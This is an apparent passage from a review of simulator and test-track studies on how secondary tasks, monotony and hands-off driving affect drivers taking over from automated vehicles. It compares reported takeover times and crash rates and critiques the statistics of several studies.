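Researchers often compare visual and cognitive load using SuRT, a visual search for an odd circle, and the 2-back, a spoken memory task. In the 2015 Munich experiment, drivers interrupted during SuRT took over about half a second later than those interrupted during the 2-back, and they came closer to a collision. In 2014, Jonas Radlmayr and colleagues had tested the same two tasks in several critical situations and found no reliable difference in takeover time. More drivers crashed with SuRT than with the 2-back, but the team concluded that a demanding memory task can be about as harmful as a mainly visual one.

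Practice may explain the disagreement. The Munich drivers knew the takeover well and had little to decide once they had seen the road, so the time they needed to look up mattered most. In less familiar traffic, the driver has to choose a response, and remembering digits could slow that choice enough to cancel the advantage of having eyes free to watch the road. Neither experiment varied practice and task together, so this explanation remains a guess.

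Drivers also use a finger to do SuRT, so the half-second doesn't measure the effect of visual load alone. Wandtner's experiment isolates visual load better. Drivers who heard the sentences and drivers who read them all answered aloud with empty hands, so the two versions differed mainly in whether drivers had to look at the task. Neither hands-on time nor braking time differed reliably between the versions.

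Markgraf, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *The Hazard Potential of Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Conditionally Automated Driving*, equalised the hands in another way. Their 14 drivers answered every task on the same numeric keypad. In one condition they sorted similar-sounding words by their first letter, and in another they searched a side screen for marked letters. In a third, a mixed-reality headset displayed the letters in front of the road scene. The car then asked them to take over in city traffic, in critical cases three seconds before a collision. The averages for the critical cases were:

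| Condition | Takeover time | Drivers braked | Would have crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 0.87 s | 81% | 38% |
| Listening, answers on keypad | 1.48 s | 78% | 35% |
| Side screen, answers on keypad | 1.55 s | 77% | 36% |
| Headset, answers on keypad | 1.31 s | 64% | 55% |

Having a task delayed drivers by roughly half a second, and the delay differed by only 0.07 seconds between tasks they heard and tasks they saw on the side screen. Markgraf and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but they tested it with 107 degrees of freedom from 14 people. This treats repeated trials by one person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look reliable. All 14 participants were relatives or friends of the research team. The safest reading is that the visual and auditory tasks delayed drivers about equally when both kept a hand on a keypad.

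The headset result is more surprising. These drivers could see the road through the display throughout and responded fastest of the three task groups, yet they braked least often and would have crashed most. Evidently they were not taking in what they saw on the road.

*How do visual and cognitive non-driving related tasks affect drivers' visual attention* (Pan, Payre and colleagues, 2024) compared 75 drivers who were watching a video, doing a spoken task that involved mental imagery, or simply monitoring the car. After the request to take back control, they had five or seven seconds before the car would reach a vehicle that had broken down or suddenly merged ahead. Drivers doing the spoken task looked mostly at the road, while those watching the video looked mostly at the screen. But both tasks made drivers' eyes move less often between different parts of the scene, and in smaller jumps.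 Pan and colleagues link this narrower scanning to slower reactions and harder braking. A driver on a phone call may therefore miss a car coming up in the next lane even while looking at the road.

Together, these experiments suggest that a purely visual task impairs takeovers only slightly when the car sounds a takeover request. The impairment could be larger when the automation fails without an audible warning.

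### Drivers who keep typing

Most comparisons assume that the task ends when the request sounds. Wandtner checked. For half of the 30 drivers the tablet stayed active during the emergency, and these 15 could do as they liked:

| Task | Gave it up | Paused, then resumed after braking | Carried on throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing and repeating | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Reading aloud | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Typing, mounted | 7 | 7 | 1 |
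| Typing, handheld | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Drivers dropped the tasks they considered most dangerous. When Wandtner asked all 30 drivers which task impaired them most, 18 chose handheld typing and 8 chose typing on the mounted tablet. Because drivers stopped the worst tasks first, the measured gap between tasks is narrower than it would otherwise be. However, almost half of the drivers with the mounted tablet resumed typing after they had braked, while they were driving manually.

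An earlier experiment by Wandtner shows how easily drivers lose this caution. Twenty drivers typed sentences on a mounted tablet, where the words appeared one at a time at a fixed pace. They earned up to 30 cents for finishing a sentence and lost the same amount for abandoning it. The takeover request came eight seconds before the car would have left its lane on a sharp bend, with about ten characters still to type. One group had a display showing how far ahead the automation would end, and the other did not. Drivers who had begun a sentence usually kept typing after the request, in 65 per cent of cases with the display and 76 per cent without it. They completed about half of the sentences while driving round the bend.

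Typing on the centre console meant that these drivers steered at least partly with one hand, which made their steering less steady. Wandtner measured the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane. It was 0.20 metres when drivers had no task, 0.23 metres when they stopped typing at the request and 0.44 metres when they carried on. Drivers who had a sentence in progress had a wheel over the line for about 8 per cent of the manoeuvre, or some 29 metres, while those who did not almost never crossed it.

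Hands-on time, or how soon drivers touched the wheel, was the same whether or not they had been typing. After typing, however, they switched off the automation and began to steer later. Some had presumably put one hand on the wheel and kept the other on the screen.

Task perseverance is psychologists' term for the urge to finish a task once begun, which grows as the end approaches. Wandtner's set-up encouraged it with money, a fixed pace and a mild hazard, whereas in the emergency drivers could pause a sentence without losing anything. Drivers chose for themselves whether to stop typing, which weakens the comparison between those who stopped and those who continued, because careful people may be more likely both to stop and to steer well. Even so, drivers who stopped kept their lane almost as well as those with no task, so much of the impairment probably came from typing after the request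 rather than before it.

An obvious remedy is to lock the device when the takeover request sounds, as Wandtner's tablet did for the other half of the 30 drivers in the emergency. They got their hands to the wheel sooner after the visual tasks than the drivers without the lock (p = 0.02), but they braked no sooner. Six drivers with the lock crashed at least once, compared with five of those without it. The locked tablet also displayed the takeover request where the driver was looking, so the message rather than the lock may have brought the hands back sooner. There was also little typing for a lock to prevent, because almost everyone stopped anyway.

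Wandtner cites a 2015 experiment by Melcher and colleagues that tested locking in a less critical takeover. Locking ought to help more there, because drivers do carry on with the task. The experiment found no measurable benefit either, although more than two thirds of the drivers felt safer. Wandtner's drivers also liked the lock, rating its acceptance 13.9 out of 15, but they were losing a sentence set by an experimenter. People might resent losing a half-written message of their own.

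Markgraf and colleagues stopped every task automatically at the takeover request, following the approach in United Nations Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems. An automatic stop can end a film on the car's own screen, but it doesn't reduce the part of the delay caused by holding something, such as a magazine or a coffee cup.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have moved towards tasks and roads that resemble everyday driving. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 drivers listen to music, watch videos, or read news and summarise it aloud, on a simulated motorway and in a simulated city. They conclude that summarising the news caused the longest delays, but their data support this only on the motorway, where takeover times rose from music to video to news. In the city, takeover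 times were longest with video.

The sizes of the effects tell more. Liu and colleagues report each one as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, a quantity called *d*z. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of people gives the usual *t* statistic, which has to exceed about 2.2 with 12 people:

| Contrast | *d*z | People | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or motorway | 0.68 | 12 | 2.4 |
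| Music or news | 0.50 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Music or video | 0.33 | 12 | 1.1 |
| Video or news | 0.09 | 13 | 0.3 |

Only the difference between city and motorway driving was statistically significant. Results for reading and summarising the news were almost the same as for watching a video, even though the news task demands much more thought. This may mean that mental effort has little additional effect when a task already occupies the eyes, but 13 participants are too few to establish that.

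Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, questioned the use of standard tasks. Their 32 drivers did one set task in some trials, and in others could choose among several and switch as they pleased. In the 20 seconds before the takeover request, drivers typically did two different tasks and never looked at the traffic when they could choose, whereas with a set task they typically looked at it once. With a free choice, they also trusted the automation more and rated their readiness to take over at 52 out of 100, compared with 62 with a set task.

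This suggests that laboratory tasks leave people more watchful than their own phones would. It is less clear whether they also make takeovers look safer. Wang and colleagues found that absorption in the tasks was more strongly linked to collisions and harsher steering when drivers had a free choice. Its links with reaction time and minimum time to collision did not differ reliably between conditions. They tested many such relationships, so some would have come out positive by chance. The result fits the older finding that secondary tasks affect how people drive after a takeover more than how quickly they take over.

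Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, collected far more takeovers than most earlier experiments. Their 41 participants sat in the cockpit of a production car surrounded by projection screens. Each person took over 32 times, 4 to 10 seconds before roadworks, while watching the road, watching a video on a tablet, playing a number puzzle on a phone or reading a printed book. The 200 collisions the team analysed were 57.3 per cent of all collisions, which implies about 350 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or more than one in four.

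Sun and colleagues used the tasks to produce a variety of driver states, aiming to predict collisions rather than rank the tasks. Their computer model uses the first moments of steering and braking to estimate how unsure and how slow the driver currently is. It predicted 89.5 per cent of the 200 collisions at least half a second ahead, compared with 22 per cent for a calculation that assumed every vehicle would hold its speed and direction. The test included only takeovers that ended in a collision, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model would raise a false alarm. Drivers took control by pressing the brake, so holding a phone or a book need not have delayed the start of the takeover, which matters if these data are used to study the effect of full hands.

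### Reading the contrasts side by side

| Experiment | Contrast | Takeover | Timing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandtner | Typing: handheld or mounted | Emergency stop, 6 s | Hands on wheel 1.78 or 1.33 s; braking not reliably different | No reliable difference |
| Wandtner | Sentences read or heard, answered aloud | Emergency stop, 6 s | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Gold and colleagues, 2015 | Hands in a bag or no task | Lane change, about 8 s | 0.7 s later | – |
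| Gold and colleagues, 2015 | Hands in a bag or no task | Stop behind a vehicle | No delay | – |
| Gold and colleagues, 2015 | SuRT or 2-back | Well practised | 0.5 s later with SuRT | Closer to collision with SuRT |
| Radlmayr and colleagues, 2014 | SuRT or 2-back | Several critical situations | No reliable difference | More crashes with SuRT |
| Zeeb and colleagues, 2017 | Text on tablet: handheld or mounted | Gust of wind | Steering 2.80 or 2.25 s | Poorer lane keeping when handheld |
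| Zeeb and colleagues, 2017 | Text on tablet: handheld or mounted | Car cutting in | Braking 3.13 or 2.91 s, possibly chance | – |
| Petermann-Stock and colleagues, 2013 | Quiz using eyes and hands, or heard | Low urgency | 1.3 s later | – |
| Eriksson and Stanton, 2017 | Held magazine or no task | No emergency | Median 6.1 or 4.6 s | – |
| Markgraf and colleagues | Letters on a side screen or spoken words, same keypad | City emergency, 3 s | 1.55 or 1.48 s | Would have crashed: 36% or 35% |
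| Pan and colleagues | Video or spoken task, or monitoring | Vehicle ahead, 5 or 7 s | Slower with a task | Harder braking with a task |

Few rows compare conditions that differ in only one way. SuRT and the 2-back place different demands on the eyes, fingers and memory, and reading a magazine differs from doing no task in almost every way. The comparisons that come closest to isolating the eyes (reading against hearing, and the two keypad tasks) show the smallest differences. Those that isolate the hands show clear delays, but only when the driver has to steer or the experimenter times the hand movements. If these few results are right, some of the harm researchers have attributed to visual tasks comes from what people were doing with their hands.

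Repeating the same hazard makes all of these differences hard to interpret. A driver who has met it four times needs only a glance to recognise it the fifth time, so a task that slows recognition will seem harmless. At the first encounter, Wandtner's drivers braked most slowly if they had been doing tasks that needed their eyes, but with six people per task this is only weak evidence. Testing each person once would solve the problem and better match real roads, where drivers usually meet a hazard only once, but it would require several times as many people.

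The situation also seems to matter more than the task. *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* (Gold, 2016) fitted statistical models to 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments. Traffic density, time budget, practice and age had large effects, while the load from secondary tasks had a rather small one. *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Radlmayr, 2020) compared different tasks in one experiment. The tasks measurably changed the drivers' state but not how well they took over, which again clearly depended on the traffic situation. Both sets of results are averages over people who mostly coped. Half a second spent putting down a device may make no difference in light traffic, but it can determine whether a driver gets round an obstacle when the next lane has only one gap.

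## Experiments that isolate cognitive load

A driver on a hands-free phone call can keep their eyes on the road and their hands empty. If the call makes a takeover worse, the cause must be the thinking it requires. Comparing spoken tasks with visual ones can't show whether this happens, since a spoken task may look harmless only because the visual one is more harmful. A proper test compares the same drivers watching the road with and without a demanding mental task.

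### A braking car at 70 mph

Goodridge and colleagues made this comparison in the University of Leeds simulator, a Jaguar cab inside a moving dome. Their 37 drivers, aged 22 to 65, each made two motorway drives of about 35 minutes in a Level 2 car, with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. On one drive they did a 2-back memory task aloud while the automation was on, and on the other they only watched the road. They rated mental demand at 79 with the 2-back and 39 without it, so the task clearly increased their cognitive load.

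Each drive included ten takeovers, with about two minutes of automated driving before each one. In four of them, the car 25 metres ahead began to brake at the instant the takeover request sounded. If the driver did nothing, the gap would close after *t* seconds, where

½ × *a* × *t*² = 25

and *a* is the deceleration of the car ahead. Braking at 5.55 m/s² gives a time budget of three seconds, and braking at 2 m/s² gives five. In the other six takeovers no car braked, so drivers could not assume that every request meant an emergency.

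| Measure | 3-second budget, no task | 5-second budget, no task | Change with the 2-back, 3-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First braking | 1.16 s | 1.28 s | −0.11 to +0.10 s |
| First hand on the wheel | 1.29 s | 1.43 s | −0.17 to +0.13 s |
| Average deceleration | 3.22 m/s² | 1.70 m/s² | −0.77 to +0.28 m/s² |
| Variation in lane position | 0.36 m | 0.25 m | −0.10 to +0.11 m |

The longer time budget delayed braking by about 0.13 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 4 metres. The shorter one made drivers brake harder and hold their lane less steadily. The 2-back task had no consistent effect on any of the four measures.

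The ranges in the last column come from converting the coefficients of the team's statistical models into seconds and metres. In the braking model, the first 0.46 seconds of every reaction is fixed, because nobody can perceive and move instantly. The 2-back multiplied the remaining 0.70 seconds of the 1.16-second average by a factor between 0.85 and 1.14.

Mental load had one small effect, on how sharply drivers steered. With three seconds available, the average sideways acceleration was 0.26 m/s² without a task and 0.21 with the 2-back. With five seconds, the pattern reversed, to 0.21 without a task and 0.26 with the 2-back. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that with three seconds, drivers without a task tried to swerve, while those doing the 2-back settled for braking. With five seconds, drivers doing the 2-back may have taken longer to decide and then had to steer more sharply.

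This explanation came after the result, and the result could be chance. For each of five driving measures, the team estimated the effect of load at the shorter time budget and how that effect changed at the longer one. If load had no effect and the ten estimates were independent, at least one would still look reliable 40 per cent of the time. A difference of 0.05 m/s² would also be hard to feel in the car.

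### How much the null result rules out

The ranges in the table are 95 per cent credible intervals. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true average effect has a 95 per cent probability of lying inside the interval. If an interval includes zero, there is no clear effect, but this is evidence of no effect only if every value in the interval is too small to matter.

For braking, the interval is fairly narrow. It makes a delay of half a second, like the one occupied hands caused in some steering takeovers, very unlikely in this situation. But it allows a delay of 0.10 seconds, close to the 0.13 seconds that the team attributes to the time budget. For lane keeping, the interval is so wide that the 2-back could have impaired performance as much as cutting the budget from five seconds to three.

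The intervals also cover only the takeovers that the team kept. The 37 drivers should have produced 296 critical takeovers, eight each, but the analysis used 241. The team removed takeovers in which the driver crashed, already had a hand on the wheel, or reacted implausibly fast or slowly, and does not report how many of the missing 55 were crashes. Drivers who crash are often those who reacted latest. If the 2-back made a few people miss the braking car altogether, the average would not show it once their takeovers were removed.

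Mental load also had little opportunity to do harm in this scenario. At 70 mph, a car covers the 25-metre gap in 0.8 seconds, so the braking car quickly filled the driver's view. Braking for it is a well-practised reaction, which, under the cognitive control hypothesis, mental load should not impair. In the critical takeovers, 84 per cent of drivers took over with the pedals, so the experiment provides little evidence about steering round an obstacle.

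The takeover request also matters because it sounded just as the car ahead began to brake. Drivers did not have to notice the danger themselves, but in a silent failure they would have to. They also did the 2-back only during the automated stretches and could forget the digits once they heard the request, whereas someone on the phone at Level 2 may still be listening to the other person while braking.

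Goodridge and colleagues left out collision warnings and automatic emergency braking so that they could measure the driver's own reaction. Many Level 2 cars have both, and in such a car a delay of a tenth of a second might matter less.

### Where drivers look while they think

Mental load narrowed the Leeds drivers' gaze. Goodridge and colleagues found that the standard deviation of horizontal gaze in the 30 seconds before each request was 10.0 degrees when drivers only watched the road and 5.4 degrees with the 2-back. Drivers doing the 2-back looked more at the centre of the road and less at the mirrors. The reduction was about twice as large as in earlier studies of manual driving, possibly because people look around more when the car is driving, so their gaze has more room to narrow.

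Narrower gaze probably did no harm in this experiment, because the danger was straight ahead. It may even have helped drivers see the braking car sooner, masking some slowing of their thinking. The same narrowing could be harmful in a lane change.

Some drivers' gaze may stay narrow after they take over. In the 30 seconds of manual driving after the request, the 2-back reduced the average spread of gaze by 0.8 degrees, but the credible interval ran from a reduction of 1.9 degrees to an increase of 0.3. The effect varied widely between drivers. Some drivers' gaze stayed about 2 degrees narrower, while others looked around as much as they did without the task. Older drivers were more likely to show the lasting effect, although age explained only a tenth of the variation. Any consequences for driving might take longer than half a minute to appear.

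### Anticipating trouble

A driver who is watching the road can often prepare for a hazard before any takeover request, for example by moving a foot towards the brake when traffic ahead bunches up. According to Goodridge and colleagues, Sun and He found in 2025 that mental load made Level 2 drivers start preparing later.

Louw and colleagues suspected something similar in 2017, after an experiment in which drivers took over from a hands-off Level 2 system. Drivers under cognitive load seemed more likely to wait for the brake lights of the car ahead before responding, and more likely to crash, but neither difference was statistically significant. Load also did not reliably change how much drivers looked at the road around the time of the takeover request.

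These findings need not conflict with the Leeds result. When a takeover request sounds at the moment of danger, drivers don't need to anticipate the danger, so the experiment can't detect whether their anticipation has suffered. At Level 2, where the automation may fail silently, drivers have to rely on anticipation. An experiment with the same braking car but no request would show whether the 2-back then delays braking.

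### Choosing what to do

Results are mixed for lane changes, which require a decision and so should be a harder test of mental load. In experiments that Goodridge and colleagues review, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that mental load had no effect on when drivers began to steer round a vehicle. Choi and colleagues (2020) found that a harder n-back did not reliably change when drivers responded or how steadily they steered, but each increase in difficulty added 0.3 seconds to the time between the first steering movement and crossing the lane line.

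Goodridge and colleagues take this delay as early evidence that mental load harms takeovers that require a decision. The delay could mean that drivers began to steer before they were ready to commit to the lane change. But a slower lane change may also just be gentler, and the drivers' steering was no less steady.

Choi's team also found that drivers who took over faster reported a higher workload. The team suggested that the load made these drivers more aware of danger, so they put their hands on the wheel sooner. It is equally possible that hurrying made the takeover feel like harder work.

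Christian Gold's experiment with a game of twenty questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that load impairs decisions. According to Jarosch and colleagues, drivers either played the game aloud or had no task, then had seven seconds to deal with traffic of varying density. Heavier traffic makes it harder to choose between braking and changing lanes, so an effect on decisions should have shown up. The game narrowed the drivers' gaze, as the 2-back did in Leeds, but did not reliably change how fast or how well they took over.

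Du and colleagues (2020) varied both an n-back task and the time budget, and found no effect of either on takeover time. But drivers usually take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget, so an experiment that missed this effect might also have missed an effect of cognitive load. The n-back task also required looking and pressing buttons, so it did not isolate cognitive load.

Goodridge and colleagues criticise the statistics in another paper by Du's team, which reported that drivers' blinking changed with the time budget. The degrees of freedom implied more than 500 participants, but the study had 102. This is apparently the same error as in the keypad experiment by Markgraf and colleagues. Blinking also differed by only about one blink in 30 seconds. These criticisms do not apply to the takeover times.

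Experiments may disagree partly because they treat all mental effort as the same. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, gave 42 drivers three kinds of task: an n-back, counting backwards from 3,000 in threes or fives, and listening to a description of a route to work out which way a traveller would be facing at the end.

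Each driver took over 21 times in about three hours, with ten seconds' notice, to leave the motorway, avoid an accident or slow down for fog. Mental load affected speed and sideways acceleration after the takeover, and takeover time depended on the kind of task. But ten seconds is long enough to finish a sum before responding, so some of the difference in takeover time may reflect how willing drivers were to abandon each task.

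There is also indirect evidence that spatial thinking matters. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested the mental abilities of 113 drivers. The drivers were reading from a side screen when the takeover request came, and had eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle while two faster cars approached in the next lane. Those who were better at remembering a sequence of positions were more likely to avoid a crash, as were those with better hand-eye coordination and those who drove more miles a year.

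A model built on these measures classified about 71 per cent of the drivers correctly. That is a modest success, because always predicting a crash would have been right for 59 per cent of people in the experiment that originally used this scenario. A driver with a good spatial memory may also be using it for another task. Still, if choosing a gap draws on spatial memory, working out a route should interfere with that choice more than remembering digits does.

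### How much the hazard matters

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that varied both the hazard and the mental task. The 38 drivers held a conversation, did a spoken 2-back task or had no task. A voice then asked them to take control because a pedestrian had walked into the road or a crashed vehicle was blocking the left lane.

Drivers with no task took an average of 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian, counted from their first braking, steering or accelerator input until they had cleared the hazard. They needed 6.5 seconds less for the crashed vehicle. The 2-back task changed the average by only 0.05 seconds, and conversation by 0.43 seconds.

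Azimi and colleagues conclude that the hazard affects a takeover far more than the secondary task does. But the confidence interval for the 2-back ran from 2.4 seconds faster to 2.5 seconds slower, so their data are compatible with an effect of a second or more. They also timed takeovers from the driver's first input, which leaves out any delay in reacting to the request. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is also too coarse to detect the delays that the Leeds experiment tested for.

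The large difference between the hazards is also hard to interpret. Drivers always met the pedestrian before the crashed vehicle, so practice may have sped up their response to the second hazard. The pedestrian stopped in the road, and waiting for someone to move probably takes longer than driving past a stationary car. The experiment shows that drivers can take much longer to deal with some hazards than others, but it is weak evidence that mental load is unimportant.

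### Thinking harder with busy hands

Wandtner tested whether mental effort makes takeovers worse when a task already occupies the eyes and hands. Fourteen drivers typed short sentences on a handheld tablet, either copying each word or putting its letters in alphabetical order, so that "drive" became "deirv". In a third condition, they listened to sentences and repeated them aloud. The emergency was a blocked lane, much as in the 30-driver experiment, with a time budget of six or eight seconds.

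Drivers rated putting the letters in order as much more mentally demanding than copying (11.1 versus 6.2 out of 15). But they touched the wheel no later than when copying (p = 0.99), which fits the idea that returning the hands is largely a reflex that thinking does not delay.

Braking was slowest after the alphabetical task, followed by copying and then the spoken task. In a conference summary, Wandtner describes this only as a tendency (p = 0.08). The test covered all three tasks together, so part of any difference could come from typing rather than thinking. Crashes, however, were more frequent after copying (four) than after the alphabetical task (two), and there were none after the spoken task. With only 28 takeovers per task, the data are too limited to show whether harder thinking adds to the harm.

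Most drivers also stopped typing for good as soon as they heard the request, so the extra thinking could only have affected them through its after-effects or through how little they knew about the road when they looked up. The experiment cannot separate these causes because no one did the alphabetical task aloud while watching the road.

### Why no task is not a neutral baseline

All these comparisons depend on what drivers do when they have no task. In the experiment by Azimi and colleagues, drivers rated the 2-back as less mentally demanding than only monitoring the car, the opposite of the ratings in Leeds. During the 2-back, they also showed fewer of the brief changes in skin conductance that accompany arousal. The team suggests that waiting for something to go wrong is itself a strain, and that a task gives drivers something definite to do.

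They also suggest that people may have neglected the 2-back to watch the road. The timing of the ratings could also have contributed, because Azimi's drivers gave theirs after each takeover and may have been judging the emergency, whereas the drivers in Leeds rated a whole drive.

Monotony has a clearer effect after a long period of automated driving. Jarosch and colleagues describe two experiments by Oliver Jarosch's team in which drivers did either an engaging quiz or a dull monitoring task. After 25 minutes, the task made no difference to the takeover. After 50 minutes without interruption, in an experiment with 73 people, it made a large one:

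| After 50 minutes | Eyes on the road | First braking |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging quiz | 0.85 s | 1.71 s |
| Monotonous monitoring | 1.18 s | 2.33 s |

The bored drivers braked 0.62 seconds later than the quiz group, and a car at 70 mph travels about 19 metres in that time. Monotony delayed their first look at the road by 0.33 seconds and added another 0.29 seconds between looking and braking. Four bored drivers hit the obstacle, compared with two in the quiz group, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion about crashes.

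The experiment compared the quiz with a task that the researchers had chosen to be tiring, so it does not show that a quiz is better than no task. A 2015 experiment by Schömig and colleagues, also in the review by Jarosch and colleagues, did include drivers with no task. Those drivers became drowsier over 15 minutes of automated driving, while those doing a quiz stayed alert. The difference in drowsiness did not affect how well they took over, perhaps because 15 minutes was too short.

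An experiment that compares a mental task with no task therefore measures the difference between two costs:

measured delay = delay from mental load − delay from monotony

If thinking about digits slows drivers by 0.2 seconds and boredom slows drivers with no task by the same amount, an experiment comparing the two groups will measure no delay, even though both are slower than they could be. If boredom slows drivers more than the task does, the task will seem to help. This may be why Neubauer and colleagues found in 2012 that drivers on a phone call braked faster in an emergency than drivers with no task.

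In Leeds, frequent takeovers interrupted the automated stretches, which lasted only about two minutes, so monotony probably had little time to build up. On a two-hour motorway trip, monotony could matter more than cognitive load. Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues, in *How to Counteract Driver Fatigue during Conditional Automated Driving*, a review of ways to keep Level 3 drivers alert, treat fatigue from monotony as a crash risk in its own right. To separate the effects of monotony and cognitive load, researchers would have to give drivers the same mental task after both short and long periods of automation.

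Azimi and colleagues propose that future cars might give drivers a light, structured task instead of leaving them with nothing to do. Drivers in their study did not take over reliably better with a task, so the support for this proposal comes mainly from workload ratings and bodily signals. The proposal makes more sense at Level 3 than at Level 2, where a task that keeps the driver awake could also draw attention away from the mirrors.

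## Experiments on driving with hands off the wheel

European rules have long required Level 2 drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel, but regulators have begun to relax them. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better …?*, compared how hands-on and hands-off drivers responded when the automation failed without warning and the car drifted towards the lane line. Hands-on drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for hands-off drivers, and all the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the line.

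Moving a hand to the wheel takes about 0.3 seconds, which is too short to explain a gap of 4.8 seconds. The hands-off drivers must have noticed the drift later, or noticed it and waited. The average also doesn't show whether most of them were slow or only a few. If most were slow, hands-off driving would delay everyone's reactions, but if only a few were, it would make rare lapses much worse. For example, if four in five had steered after 4 seconds, the rest would have had to average more than 26 seconds to bring the overall average up to 8.5.

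### The German carmakers' project

A much larger project, reported in fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), reached the opposite conclusion. The VDA, the German carmakers' association, commissioned it from fka, an engineering company in Aachen, which worked with two German universities and a partner company in California. Germany did not allow hands-free driving at Level 2 at the time, and the project team presented its main findings to a regulatory task force in January 2023. The study designs deserve close scrutiny because the carmakers had an interest in the result.

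The project included four simulator studies. The second mainly tested whether drivers confused the car's modes, and the third tested how soon the car should warn a driver who looks away. Neither the complexity of the system nor an earlier warning changed how soon drivers intervened. The first and fourth studies are more relevant to driving with hands off the wheel.

In the first experiment, 60 people drove for 45 minutes in a simulator in Munich. Twenty drove manually, 20 used a Level 2 system that required them to keep their hands on the wheel, and 20 used one that let them take their hands off. The hands-on system warned drivers after 15 seconds without a hand on the wheel. The hands-off system tracked drivers' gaze and warned them after five seconds of looking away. Drivers in all three groups could earn €30 by reading short texts on a mounted tablet and typing one-word answers.

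Towards the end of the drive, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a broken-down car, but drivers received no takeover request. Hands-off drivers took control after 6.0 seconds on average and hands-on drivers after 6.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the participants' car began emergency braking after five seconds, and this happened for 17 of the 19 drivers with usable data in each group. Because nearly all drivers reacted too late, the event could not show whether hand position mattered.

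Drivers had more chance to prepare for roadworks earlier in the drive, which were signposted several hundred metres ahead. The hands-off group did better there. Their minimum time to collision averaged 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the hands-on group (p = 0.01), and they steered less sharply.

The gaze warnings probably explain this advantage. Hands-off drivers received an average of 129, or one every 21 seconds, while hands-on drivers received two or three warnings about their hands. The hands-off group looked at the road for 24 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the hands-on group. Because the groups differed in both hand position and gaze warnings, the study cannot isolate the effect of hand position, but it shows that hands-free driving with gaze warnings can be at least as safe as hands-on driving without them.

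### Silent drift in the simulator

The project's fourth study most closely matches the experiment by Hussain and colleagues. Eighty-five people took part in Germany and California. The car twice drifted silently towards a barrier beside a narrow hard shoulder, first at 0.6 metres per second and later at 0.2. The fka team adapted this event from a 2022 test-track study by Schneider and colleagues. Before each drift, drivers began reading texts on the car's centre screen and answering questions about them aloud, which left their hands free.

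| Measure | Hands-on system | Hands-off system |
|---|---|---|
| First intervention, average of both drifts | 6.10 s | 6.24 s |
| Stayed in lane, fast drift | 14 of 39 | 13 of 37 |
| Stayed in lane, slow drift | 21 of 38 | 16 of 37 |
| Share of Level 2 driving with no hand on the wheel | 24% | 85% |

The two groups looked at the road for about the same share of the time, so this study tests the effect of having hands off the wheel more fairly than the first one did. Judging by the reported test statistic, the difference of 0.14 seconds has a margin of error of about half a second either way. This rules out an average delay of several seconds between the groups, but not a 0.3-second delay from reaching for the wheel.

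The groups also differed less than their names suggest. Video of 33 participants indicated that only somewhat more than half of the hands-off group had their hands off when the drift began. Drivers with the hands-on system had theirs off for about a quarter of the drive. If these proportions held at the moment of failure, with exactly half of the hands-off group hands-free, then

measured difference = true difference × (0.50 − 0.24).

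Because the study mixed hand positions, a true delay of one second would appear as only about a quarter of a second, too small to distinguish from noise. A delay of 4.8 seconds would still appear as about 1.2 seconds, well outside the margin of error. The mixing therefore weakens the study but does not explain why its result differs from that of Hussain and colleagues.

Two drivers in the fourth study hit a barrier, and both had a hand on the wheel beforehand. One was using the hands-off system but was accustomed to a hands-on one. When a warning to look at the road came just before the fast drift, this driver nudged the wheel, as if the warning were to hold it, and glanced up for less than a tenth of a second. That was enough to end the warning. The other driver was using the hands-on system where a lane ended, and responded to the takeover request by putting a second hand on the wheel and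 staring at the dashboard until the message disappeared.

At the same lane end, fka also compared drivers by their actual hand positions. The request came two or four seconds before the lane ended. In the hands-off group, the 12 drivers with no hand on the wheel intervened an average of 0.91 seconds after the request, compared with 0.72 seconds for the 9 who were holding it. The slowest driver of all, at 2.96 seconds, had been holding the wheel. These groups are small, and drivers chose their own hand positions, so one group may have included more cautious people than the other.

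fka concluded from all four studies that hands-free driving does not lengthen intervention times if the car monitors the driver's gaze. This conclusion applies to drivers whose hands are empty or briefly tapping a fixed screen. The project did not test drivers who were handling objects.

### An obstacle straight ahead

In a Swedish test-track experiment, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) had 76 people spend half an hour supervising a Volvo they believed was automated. Thirty had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the other 46 did not have to. Both groups received reminders to look at the road, so the experiment separates hand position from gaze monitoring, which the German project's first study could not do. The car ahead then swerved and revealed a balloon car or a rubbish bag about three seconds away. The Volvo did not warn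 the driver or brake.

Sixty of the drivers had received the same training, and half of these were required to keep their hands on the wheel. The median driver with this requirement began steering 1.31 seconds before reaching the object. The median driver without it began slightly earlier, 1.58 seconds before, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.53). Among all 76 drivers, 9 of the 30 with the requirement crashed, as did 12 of the 46 without it.

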